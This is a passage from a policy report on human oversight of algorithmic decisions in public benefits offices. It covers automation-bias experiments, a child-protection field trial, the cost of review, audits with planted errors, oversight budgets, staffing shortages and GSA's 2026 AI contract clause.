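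Green found all three approaches weak. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and most of the evidence he reviewed suggested that they can't. Police in London judged face recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the seven policies defined meaningful involvement precisely, but it usually meant that people could override the system, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Many officials can already override the system but don't make better decisions as a result, and the other two abilities are very hard to achieve.

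Better wording would not solve the problem behind these findings. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts something more accurately than staff do, but then asks the same staff to recognise when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence.

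Green also objects that human oversight can shift blame from vendors and managers to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. In the benefits office, a manager could likewise blame a wrongly stopped payment on the caseworker who clicked "accept", although the manager set the four-minute limit.

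Green would keep the caseworker but make the agency prove that she can do the job. Under his proposal for institutional oversight, an agency would first have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm could make most decisions. For cases in between, the agency would need experiments showing that people make better decisions with the tool than without it, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

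The American rules cover part of this. OMB requires tests and an impact assessment, but neither has to include evidence that reviewers catch errors, and the official who accepts the risk works for the agency that wants the system.

### What experiments have found

Much of the evidence Green cited came from laypeople, older kinds of automation or the criminal courts. More recent experiments have tested people whose jobs are closer to the caseworker's. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers who work for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that they were right 53 per cent of the time for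 some caseworkers and always right for others.

Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. The best chatbots, with 96 to 100 per cent accuracy, raised this by 27 percentage points, and even the worst, with 53 to 73 per cent accuracy, raised it by 8. But on easy questions, which unaided caseworkers answered best, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected some correct suggestions. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22 per cent on their own.

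These results support Green's claim that people struggle to tell good advice from bad, but they also show that a tool can help people who are poor at checking it. How far the results apply to a benefits office is uncertain. The caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, so they lacked the documents a reviewer could consult. Real chatbots also fall short of the highest accuracy tested in the experiment. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of 459 SNAP questions, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, was right about 77 per cent of the time.

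Professionals do no better at spotting discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working mainly at the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others from one that was not. They were just as likely to follow either system, according to a summary by EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so the choice of system affected the decisions, and the reviewers did not make up for a bad one. The EDPS adds that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

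Other research suggests that the results depend on the participants and tasks chosen. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work, and these included all four studies that found no bias. Testing with laypeople first, as Green proposes, might therefore rule out a tool that trained caseworkers would handle well.

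Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and wrong suggestions significantly lowered the accuracy of even the experienced radiologists.

### A field trial in child protection

The best evidence against the pessimists comes from an American county where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with a sample of 4,681. For a random set of reported families, teams of about five workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions and were free to ignore it.

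Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups roughly halved, but these reductions were not statistically significant. The teams investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, though Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

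The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed at home. They had information the algorithm lacked and could discuss it with colleagues.

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it is strong evidence that an algorithm can help officials make better decisions. The evidence that officials improve on the algorithm is weaker because, for legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone. They instead estimated how it would have performed and concluded that people with the score would probably have done better.

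The result shows that human review of algorithms can work, which Green did not deny. He allowed that better design could improve it and wanted evidence from practitioners before an agency adopts a tool. An agency that ran a trial like this one would be doing much of what he asks. The benefits office could not assume it would get the same result, because its caseworker works alone, has four minutes and sees a recommendation to stop a payment instead of a score that helps her decide where to look.

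### Reasons to keep a person anyway

There are reasons to involve people besides accuracy. A legal article on the EU's AI Act, also called *Better Together*, links human oversight to fairness, in which it includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. A cleaner whose payment is about to stop may want someone to hear her explanation and take responsibility for the answer, even if the average error rate stays the same. That is a good reason to have a caseworker and to give the caseworker time to talk to her on the phone, since someone who approves a score without speaking to her provides no empathy and little accountability.

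Green's alternative also has weaknesses. Elected councillors can misjudge a technical report just as caseworkers can misjudge a score, and a council keen to cut fraud might approve a tool that treats claimants badly. Public approval also takes months, which is hard to justify for a small tool, though Green would require it only for tools above some threshold of risk.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a larger role for the courts. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system that records its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Judges would defer to an agency that had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency could reuse one audit across thousands of decisions, so the cost would not rise with every claim. But a court usually acts only after somebody sues, and many benefit claimants don't know that an algorithm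 was involved in their case.

The EDPS favours keeping reviewers and building an organisation that does not trust them too much. It cites six principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, which include rotating people out of oversight roles, involving several people in reviews, letting courts hear challenges and publishing test results. This seems the most practical course for an office that already has a system. The caseworker still handles individual claims, and someone else has to measure how many mistakes she catches.

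### How much checking costs

In this example, a larger agency handles 100,000 cases a year, each with an AI recommendation. Five per cent of the recommendations, or 5,000, are wrong, and each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviews. The catch rates in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| | Two minutes per case | Fifteen minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 3,333 | 25,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 2.2 | 16.7 |
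| Assumed share of errors caught | 30% | 70% |
| Errors found | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Errors missed | 3,500 | 1,500 |

The longer review needs more than seven times as many people, who find a little over twice as many errors. Each additional error takes almost 11 hours of work to find. That might be worthwhile if the error would have led to a family's eviction, but a poor use of staff time if it would have delayed a small refund.

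Reviewers also make errors by rejecting correct recommendations. In this example, 95,000 recommendations are correct. If the two-minute reviewers wrongly reject 2 per cent of them, they create 1,900 errors while removing 1,500, so the agency makes more mistakes than it would without them. The break-even rate of wrongful rejection is about 1.6 per cent for the short review and 3.7 per cent for the long one, if all errors matter equally. An agency that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch would not notice these added errors.

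Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on riskier cases. Suppose half of all errors are in 10,000 claims from people with irregular pay. Spending fifteen minutes on each of those claims would take 1.7 reviewers and find 1,750 errors. A two-minute review of every claim would find fewer errors and need more staff. But nobody would review the other 90,000 claims, and 2,500 of those would have wrong recommendations. The agency would also need to know where its errors are concentrated, and the law may require a person to take part in every decision.

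### How to tell whether reviewers catch errors

Many agencies would start with the override rate because their software already records it. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. A low override rate like this may reflect either a good tool or inattentive reviewers. Researchers face the same problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which includes agreement with good advice.

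In the example above, reviewers who catch 30 per cent of the errors and never reject a correct recommendation would override 1.5 per cent of recommendations. Perfect reviewers of a system that is wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time would have the same override rate. Similarly, a team that overrides 5 per cent of recommendations might have found all 5,000 errors, or found 1,500 and wrongly rejected 3,500 correct recommendations. A minimum override rate would therefore be a mistake, because caseworkers could meet it by overriding recommendations at random.

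Planted errors directly measure what reviewers catch. Airport security uses a version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The benefits office could add 100 invented claims with wrong recommendations to a quarter's work, and make sure no decision on them reached a real household. If caseworkers caught 30, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 20 and 40 per cent. The office should also plant claims with correct recommendations, or a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Caseworkers should know that the tests exist but not which claims are tests. The hardest part is inventing realistic mistakes, because staff may spot an obvious fake and still miss the five-payday error.

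Random audits use real mistakes instead. An experienced colleague re-examines a random sample of finished cases from the beginning, without seeing the score or the first decision. In the 100,000-case example, an audit of 1,000 accepted recommendations should find about 36 errors if reviewers catch 30 per cent of the system's errors, and about 16 if they catch 70 per cent. At an hour per case, this would take two-thirds of one person's working year. A separate sample of rejected recommendations would show how often reviewers made a decision worse. An office whose system flags only some claims would also need to sample the rest.

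An audit finds mistakes only after the decision, as the EDPS points out, so some families will already have lost money. Families outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their case. The EDPS recommends sampling different groups of people and checking more often where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. For the most serious decisions, a second person can review the case before the decision takes effect.

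The office can also test how much the score influences its staff. If caseworkers record a preliminary decision before they see the score, auditors can count how often caseworkers then change their decisions and check whether the changes are improvements. Green cites evidence that recording a preliminary decision can itself lead to better decisions. This step takes extra time, so the office might use it for a random tenth of claims.

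*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a week-long seminar discussed similar measures, such as how often reviewers detect and override wrong outputs. They also proposed comparing different designs of the same job. For example, the benefits office could give half its caseworkers a screen with the payslip figures beside the score and see whether they catch more planted errors than the other half.

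Most agencies will probably begin with a checklist, which is much cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives example items based on Article 14 of the AI Act: the overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust AI, is adequately trained, and has a stop button. An auditor can check all three in an afternoon. The list helps find offices with no training or no way to stop the system, but a caseworker could satisfy every item and still miss the cleaner's five paydays. Without concrete standards, an agency can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

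Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. If a system can stop a family's housing payments, the office should run an experiment even when the checklist result is perfect. But a good experiment requires someone who can design it and interpret the results, and the office may have to repeat it when new caseworkers arrive or the supplier updates the system.

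## Money, staff and technical skills

The benefits office can plant errors, audit finished claims and compare screen designs, but this work takes staff time for as long as the system runs, and the supplier's licence fee doesn't cover it. An office with a sound oversight plan may still not carry it out because it has no budget for the work or no staff who know how to do it.

### What the licence leaves out

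Before launch, experienced caseworkers have to work through test claims by hand to establish the right answers. A security team has to approve the software before it handles claimants' data. Once the system is running, the office has to train new caseworkers and handle claimants' appeals, and an analyst has to monitor the error rates. A contract manager has to read the supplier's reports and request anything missing.

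The table below gives an illustrative budget, with staff time at an assumed £40 an hour. It excludes the caseworkers' ordinary review of flagged claims.

| Cost | First year | Each later year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | £80,000 | £20,000 | An hour for each of 2,000 test claims, then 500 new ones a year |
| Security approval | £40,000 | £10,000 | Full review, then updates |
| Training | £12,000 | £6,000 | Two days for 20 caseworkers, then one day a year |
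| Monitoring | £75,000 | £75,000 | Audit of 1,000 finished claims, plus a half-time analyst |
| Appeals | £72,000 | £72,000 | 300 appeals at six hours each |
| Contract management | £35,000 | £35,000 | A half-time manager |
| Total | £314,000 | £218,000 | |

The office would spend about £1.2 million over five years, almost three-quarters of it after the first year. A worse system would cost more, because more people would appeal and the analyst would have more to investigate.

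Security approval can also delay a purchase. American agencies generally need cloud services to pass the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets their security. In GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), officials at three of the 12 agencies studied said that waiting for this approval had delayed their purchases of AI products. Political Bytes (2026) reports that FedRAMP now operates with what the program calls "an absolute minimum of support staff".

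### Budgets that stop at launch

Governments often pay for new technology as a project, with a business case, a fixed sum and an end date. The project budget covers buying and installing the system. When the system goes live, the project team breaks up and the remaining costs move to an operating budget that also pays for salaries and rent. In the example, project money might cover the first £314,000, but the £218,000 a year after that would have to come from money that could otherwise be used to hire more caseworkers.

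*Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that departments need an approved business case to secure funding, often before they know how best to organise the work. Digital leaders told the auditors that this rewards business cases that promise high returns and give a false impression of certainty. Commercial teams may then remove, as "savings", features that specialists requested to keep a system secure and maintainable. They could easily cut a requirement to export the benefits system's logs for the same reason, since doing so would lower the price at signing and the problem would appear only when somebody needed the logs.

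Interviewees told the auditors that departments also put substantial resources into signing a contract and too little into managing it afterwards. In the years after an AI contract is signed, the supplier updates the software and claimants' circumstances change, so an office that cuts spending on contract management loses the monitoring it most needs.

Permanent funding for oversight risks paying for forms nobody reads. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, interviewed American Chief AI Officers and warned that short deadlines and a tight focus on risk rules could feed "compliance theater". A business case could guard against both unfunded and useless checks by stating each check's yearly cost, the budget that will pay for it and the mistakes it should catch. The agency could then drop a check that catches nothing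 without cutting the others.

### Prices that rise with use

Until recently, American agencies could get leading chatbots for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged discounts under a programme called OneGov. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini for Government. That deal expired in November 2026, and Google extended its arrangement with GSA again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

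Other suppliers have moved to charging by the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI switched from a flat fee to usage-based pricing in September (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*), under a new deal that runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). In October, Anthropic agreed to a 40 per cent discount on token use with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA also began charging agencies for USAi, its own shared and previously free AI platform (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

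Usage pricing is fair in that an agency that barely uses a tool pays little, but the bill is hard to predict because the same task can consume very different numbers of tokens. McKinsey, a consultancy, explains that an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, may call a model many times for one request. Suppose the benefits office adds an assistant to its case management software, at an illustrative price of £4 per million tokens. A short summary of a claim uses 10,000 tokens and costs 4p, so 100,000 summaries a year cost £4,000. The supplier then replaces the summary with an agent that reads every document and compares the wages with employers' reports. If this takes 500,000 tokens per claim, the yearly bill rises to £200,000. A 40 per cent discount would cut it to £120,000, still thirty times the £4,000 the office had budgeted.

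The agent might well be worth the money if it finds the cleaner's five paydays, but the office set its budget a year earlier, when the tool did something simpler. State governments face the same problem. Gartner scheduled a session for October 2026, the *State and Local Government Roundtable*, on forecasting usage and preventing unexpected bills. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly, according to Political Bytes. A limit protects the budget, but an office that reaches it in the third week of the month needs caseworkers who can still do the job without the tool.

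Under usage pricing, the office also pays for each test run. With a flat fee, it could run the agent on its 2,000 test claims as often as it liked. At £2 a claim, each run would cost £4,000, and the office would want one after every significant update. A manager who has overspent on tokens may be tempted to skip the test, since no claimant would notice.

### Spending on AI and spending on oversight

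*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, found that the money federal agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which includes options that agencies may never use, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of that potential value. The other agencies' AI contracts are therefore worth up to about $1 billion in total, including $197 million at Commerce and $138 million at Health and Human Services, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

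Spending on oversight is much harder to find. Wang and colleagues searched the 2025 budget requests of 266 agencies and found that only 18 explicitly asked for money for a Chief AI Officer. Outside Defense, the average request for running such an office was $270,000. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and none except Defense asked for more than nine people. The Commerce Department described AI governance as a "broadly unfunded" requirement.

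If all 18 agencies had asked for the average amount, the total would have been under $5 million. That total can't be compared directly with the $1 billion, which is the most that contracts might eventually cost, because the requests cover a single year and followed the Biden administration's rules. The requests also don't measure oversight spending exactly, since Chief AI Officers promote AI as well as govern it, and agencies pay for some of the checking from privacy, security or general IT budgets. Defense's $435 million request for its Chief Digital and AI Officer isn't an oversight figure either, because it covers that office's whole mission.

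There appears to be no government-wide total for what agencies spend on testing, monitoring, human review and appeals. Without one, no one can settle whether oversight is underfunded or a burden on adoption. Congress could ask agencies to report these costs for each high-impact system in their inventories, although agencies would need common rules for counting caseworkers' time.

Savings are easier to count than the cost of checking AI systems. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) puts the reported savings from OneGov at more than $1.6 billion by August 2026. A cheaper licence doesn't reduce the cost of checking a system, and may increase the total cost of checking if the low price leads more offices to adopt AI. In GAO's study, seven of the 12 agencies had trouble funding the generative AI projects they wanted. An agency that can't afford all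 the tools it wants is unlikely to fund checks on them voluntarily.

Denford and colleagues see this as a matter of policy as well as money. They describe the Trump administration's approach as "adoption-led governance", in which officials succeed mainly by getting systems into use. Reviewers still have a role, but they are under pressure to help systems launch instead of deciding when they are ready. The approach may suit agencies with strong technical staff, but Denford and colleagues expect it to widen the gap between those agencies and the rest.

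### Skills at each stage

The benefits office needs different knowledge at different stages of the system's life, and no single specialist is likely to have all of it.

| Stage | Skills needed | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Defining requirements | Casework, data, the office's existing systems | The contract asks for a fraud score but not for the reasons or the logs |
| Judging bids | Understanding of the technology and of what it should cost | The office believes an accuracy claim that the bidder measured on easy cases |
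| Testing | Statistics, experiment design, knowledge of claimants' lives | The average result looks good and nobody tests people with weekly pay |
| Monitoring | Data analysis, contract management | Errors rise after an update, and the office either misses them or can't make the supplier respond |
| Leaving | Data engineering, procurement law, knowledge of how staff use the system | The office can't describe what a replacement must do, so it renews |

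Managers most often underestimate the first row. The National Audit Office explains that a department buying a digital system has to do much of the design itself before it signs, whereas a government commissioning a bridge can leave the design to the builder. Only the department knows how the new software must fit its existing work. If it leaves the details until later, problems may be too fundamental to fix through an ordinary contract change. The auditors also found that unqualified people sometimes assessed bids.

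A review examined five large British programmes whose costs had risen by more than £3 billion in total, or at least 26 per cent, with combined delays of 29 years. The way departments dealt with suppliers was a factor in all five. In the programme for electronically tagging offenders, trust between the government and its supplier broke down. The £3 billion can't all be attributed to missing skills, because inflation and a three-year delay in completing the rollout explained most of the increase for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit.

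Some departments had staff with the right skills but did not use them. Several chief digital and information officers told the auditors that commercial teams excluded them from purchases or consulted them only after the department had signed the contract. Commercial teams were also reluctant to let technical staff talk to suppliers before a competition because they feared breaking procurement law, but the auditors thought such talks were often possible without harming the competition. For these departments, inviting their own engineers to the first meeting would be quicker and cheaper than hiring more.

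American agencies have a similar shortage among senior officials. Wang and colleagues identified 80 Chief AI Officers in October 2024 and found that 89 per cent held another senior post. Just over half had identifiable technology experience outside government, and fewer had worked specifically on AI. A chief information officer who takes on the extra title may know the agency's systems very well, which helps with installation and security, but may know less about whether a test of 2,000 claims is large enough to detect discrimination.

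### Departures and recruitment

Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports 19,519 departures from technology, data and telecommunications jobs in the US government between 20 January and the end of 2025. Agencies hired so few replacements that the net loss was 17,228. Layoffs accounted for only about 450 departures. Most of the others retired, resigned or accepted the administration's offer of deferred resignation, though many say they did not leave voluntarily, citing toxic workplaces or threats of dismissal.

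Across all occupations, more than 386,000 federal employees had left by March 2026, while agencies had hired about 123,000, according to Federal News Network (2026). Nextgov/FCW reported that the departures slowed the modernisation of tax systems and stalled work on a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major system failures. He may be right about systems that fail visibly, but a scoring system that nobody monitors can keep running and produce wrong scores without any disruption that a chief information officer would see.

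These figures also don't show how many of the people who left could test an AI system or manage an AI contract. Many did other work, such as running networks. A vacancy rate for AI testing and contract management skills would be more useful, but neither the American nor the British government appears to publish one.

The main American response is Tech Force, a scheme that OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. It started slowly, with about 200 people hired and 10 at work by May 2026. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 were at work by November, half the target for the first group. Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was "going really well". The 500 equal about 3 per cent of the net loss in 2025, but the number is large by the standards of earlier schemes. LawAI's *US Tech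 Force* compares Tech Force with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, whose 2024 group had 70 fellows.

A lack of candidates does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) told agencies in June that 3,529 qualified people were available to hire, 1,829 of them in technology. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. According to FedScoop, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily placed him on leave.

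Tech Force brings young people into a workforce that needs them. Kupor told Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2026) that close to half of federal employees are within ten years of retirement age. The share under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 per cent during the cuts, according to the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, quoted in Nextgov/FCW. In August OPM set a goal that at least a third of outside hires should be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). But new engineers need experienced colleagues who remember why the last contract went wrong. If the benefits office signs a five-year contract and relies on two-year recruits, the person who designed the tests will leave before the contract is half over.

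UK public bodies spend at least £14 billion a year on digital technology. About 28,000 people worked in the government's digital and data profession in 2023, around 5 per cent of the civil service, but far fewer combine technical and purchasing knowledge. The National Audit Office counted 15 people in the central team that managed relations with the 19 largest digital suppliers, and four recently working on digital purchasing at the Central Digital and Data Office, then the government's centre of technical expertise. The auditors saw no evidence that the centre had formally assessed which digital purchasing skills it needed or planned how to recruit them. They also noted that headcount limits can worsen a known shortage, because a department may have money for a contractor but no permission to employ anyone.

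Pay is part of the problem in both countries, but it is hard to establish how much it contributes. Six of the 12 agencies in GAO's study had difficulty attracting or developing generative AI specialists. GAO noted that private employers compete for the same people, but it did not estimate the pay gap.

### How dependence grows

Suppose the benefits office's only data scientist leaves. The office still has to write requirements for the next version of its scoring system, so it asks the supplier what to include. The supplier describes features that its own product has. It also offers to run the annual test, and the office accepts because nobody else can. Two years later, the caseworkers know how to operate the system, but nobody remembers how the old test claims were chosen or which groups they covered. When the contract comes up for renewal, the office can't tell whether a rival's cheaper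 product is better or worse, so it renews and asks the supplier for advice again.

Every decision in that sequence is reasonable, since the supplier knows its product best and a manager with no data scientist has few alternatives. The harm accumulates because the office's staff stop practising each task the supplier takes over.

Parts of this loop are well documented. More than half of the agencies GAO studied mainly bought generative AI instead of building it. The National Audit Office found that departments short of combined digital and commercial skills may write contracts to suit what their officials can manage, even when the work needs something else. It also described how old systems become "black boxes" that only the original supplier understands. When the Home Office renewed support for the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974, no other company came forward, and the existing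 supplier won a new £48 million contract in 2022. The evidence for the whole loop is weaker, because nobody appears to have followed a group of agencies over time to measure how much losing experts increases their dependence on suppliers.

Recruitment can also deepen dependence on vendors. OPM lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Palantir and xAI, which all sell AI to government, among the initial private partners of Tech Force. FedScoop reported that the partners provide training and lend some of their workers to government for temporary jobs. Agencies gain knowledge that they could not easily get elsewhere, but an engineer who learned about AI from one supplier may judge every product by how closely it resembles that supplier's. At a minimum, an agency should keep borrowed staff out of decisions about their employer's contracts and get some training from people with nothing to sell.

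The National Audit Office wants departments to talk to suppliers earlier and treat them as partners, because suppliers have experience that officials lack. Keeping them at a distance would therefore not solve the problem. The office uses the term "intelligent client" for a customer that understands the supplier and can make it meet the government's needs. A department can take a lot of advice from a company if somebody on its own staff can recognise bad advice.

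### Remedies and their limits

A central team of experts can help many agencies with problems that each one faces only once every few years. The UK used such a team in its negotiations with Microsoft. The Crown Commercial Service, which arranges shared purchases, had negotiated a three-year agreement that was mostly about volume discounts. When it expired in April 2024 with no renewal agreed, officials extended it briefly and brought in the Central Digital and Data Office to seek more strategic value. The auditors thought this approach could become a model if it worked.

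Central teams are easy to cut, however, because no single agency depends on them every day. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, its team of technologists who helped other agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). Kupor argues that Tech Force improves on the earlier model because its members work full time inside agencies, whereas the US Digital Service, another central team, moved from project to project. An engineer inside the benefits office will learn more about housing claims, but she will have fewer colleagues who have seen the same product fail elsewhere. Money for central technology oversight has also been tight. The White House asked for $19 million for the account that has historically supported the federal chief information officer, but new appropriations would provide $8 million, according to FedScoop.

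Training is the most popular remedy. Wang and colleagues examined the compliance plans of 42 agencies and found that 37 planned to train their staff, while only 12 planned to create or expand a dedicated AI team. The Treasury Department has separate courses for general users, technical experts, purchasing staff and leaders, which makes sense because a contracting officer doesn't need to know how to train a model. Training works best for people who will use it soon. A contracting officer who learns to question accuracy claims but doesn't buy an AI system for two years will forget most of it. NASA officials told GAO that the material also goes out of date quickly.

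Higher pay would help departments keep people whom private employers want, particularly the few who understand both contracts and technology. It would do little where a department has reached its headcount limit, takes months to bring in people it has already chosen, or does not tell its chief digital officer about purchases. The National Audit Office recommends that departments refuse to approve large digital contracts until digital experts agree that the requirements are clear and deliverable. Following this recommendation would cost less than a general pay rise and would make the existing experts harder to ignore.

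Shared evaluators could save the most money on products that many offices use. If 30 benefits offices each spent £80,000 building a test set for the same system, they would spend £2.4 million in total. A shared team could build a test set three times as large for £240,000, and each office could spend £20,000 adding claims from its own population, for a total of £840,000. The local claims are essential because a system that works for salaried workers in one city may fail where most people have seasonal jobs.

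AI tools can do some of the checking and make a good auditor more productive, but they are a poor substitute for one. A language model could read the notes on finished claims and pick out decisions that contradict the evidence, much as the AI flags did in Chohlas-Wood's simulation. An office's only auditor could then focus on the claims most likely to be wrong. The office also has to test the checking tool by planting errors for it to find, and a tool from the same supplier may miss the same errors as the scoring system. At the £2 per claim in the earlier example, checking all 100,000 claims would cost £200,000.

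### Small offices and poorer countries

Much of the cost of oversight is fixed. An £80,000 test set costs 40p per household for an office that serves 200,000 households, and £16 for one that serves 5,000. Wang and colleagues found that even within the US federal government, smaller agencies have struggled with limited funding for AI. Many small bureaus rely on plans that their parent departments wrote.

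In a small town, or in a ministry in a poorer country, one official may write the requirements, choose the supplier, install the software and answer complaints about it. She knows the whole system, which officials in large departments often don't. But she can't independently review her own impact assessment, and when she takes another job, the office loses all its expertise. She also has little bargaining power with a global supplier, because her contract is a very small part of its sales.

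A donor or national government may pay for a system but not its running costs, leaving a small office without an analyst to monitor it. A ministry that pays a supplier in dollars also bears exchange-rate risk. If its currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the same bill costs 25 per cent more in local currency.

Such an office could not realistically adopt a full set of American or European procedures. It could share an evaluator with its neighbours, or use a test that a larger government has published and add a few hundred local claims. It could also choose a simpler tool, such as a fixed rule that flags any claim where declared and reported wages differ by more than 10 per cent. Such a rule would still have flagged the cleaner with five paydays, but the official could have read it, seen the reason for the flag and corrected the rule herself.

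## Writing supplier independence into contracts

Unlike an official who wrote her own flagging rule and can correct it whenever she likes, an office that buys a scoring system can do only what the contract and the supplier allow. Once the office depends on the system, the supplier has little reason to give away logs, test access or help with leaving. In 2026, GSA wrote a standard clause to settle some of these rights in advance. It published drafts in March and June, issued the final version in late September, and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October.

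### How GSA's clause changed

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI. It made the government the owner of everything agencies put into a system or got out of it, and required suppliers to use only American AI. Agencies could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Suppliers also had to make commercial efforts to keep their systems free of "ideological dogmas".

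After strong objections from industry, GSA issued a softer second draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it dropped the ban on foreign AI, narrowed the government's licence and let suppliers keep trade secrets out of their documentation. Agencies also had to give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. But the draft's duties still applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). At a listening session in July, GSA officials asked for specific, constructive feedback they could act on, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. GSA also received more than 75 written comments.

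GSA issued the final version as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that takes effect before any formal rulemaking. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The final clause covers fewer systems than the March draft. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies to chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause would cover the benefits office's assistant that summarises claims, but not its scoring system if that is an ordinary statistical model, even though a score can lead to a stopped payment. If the office wants the same rights over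 the scoring system, it has to write them into the contract itself.

| Subject | March draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI capabilities | Products with a large language model as a material feature |
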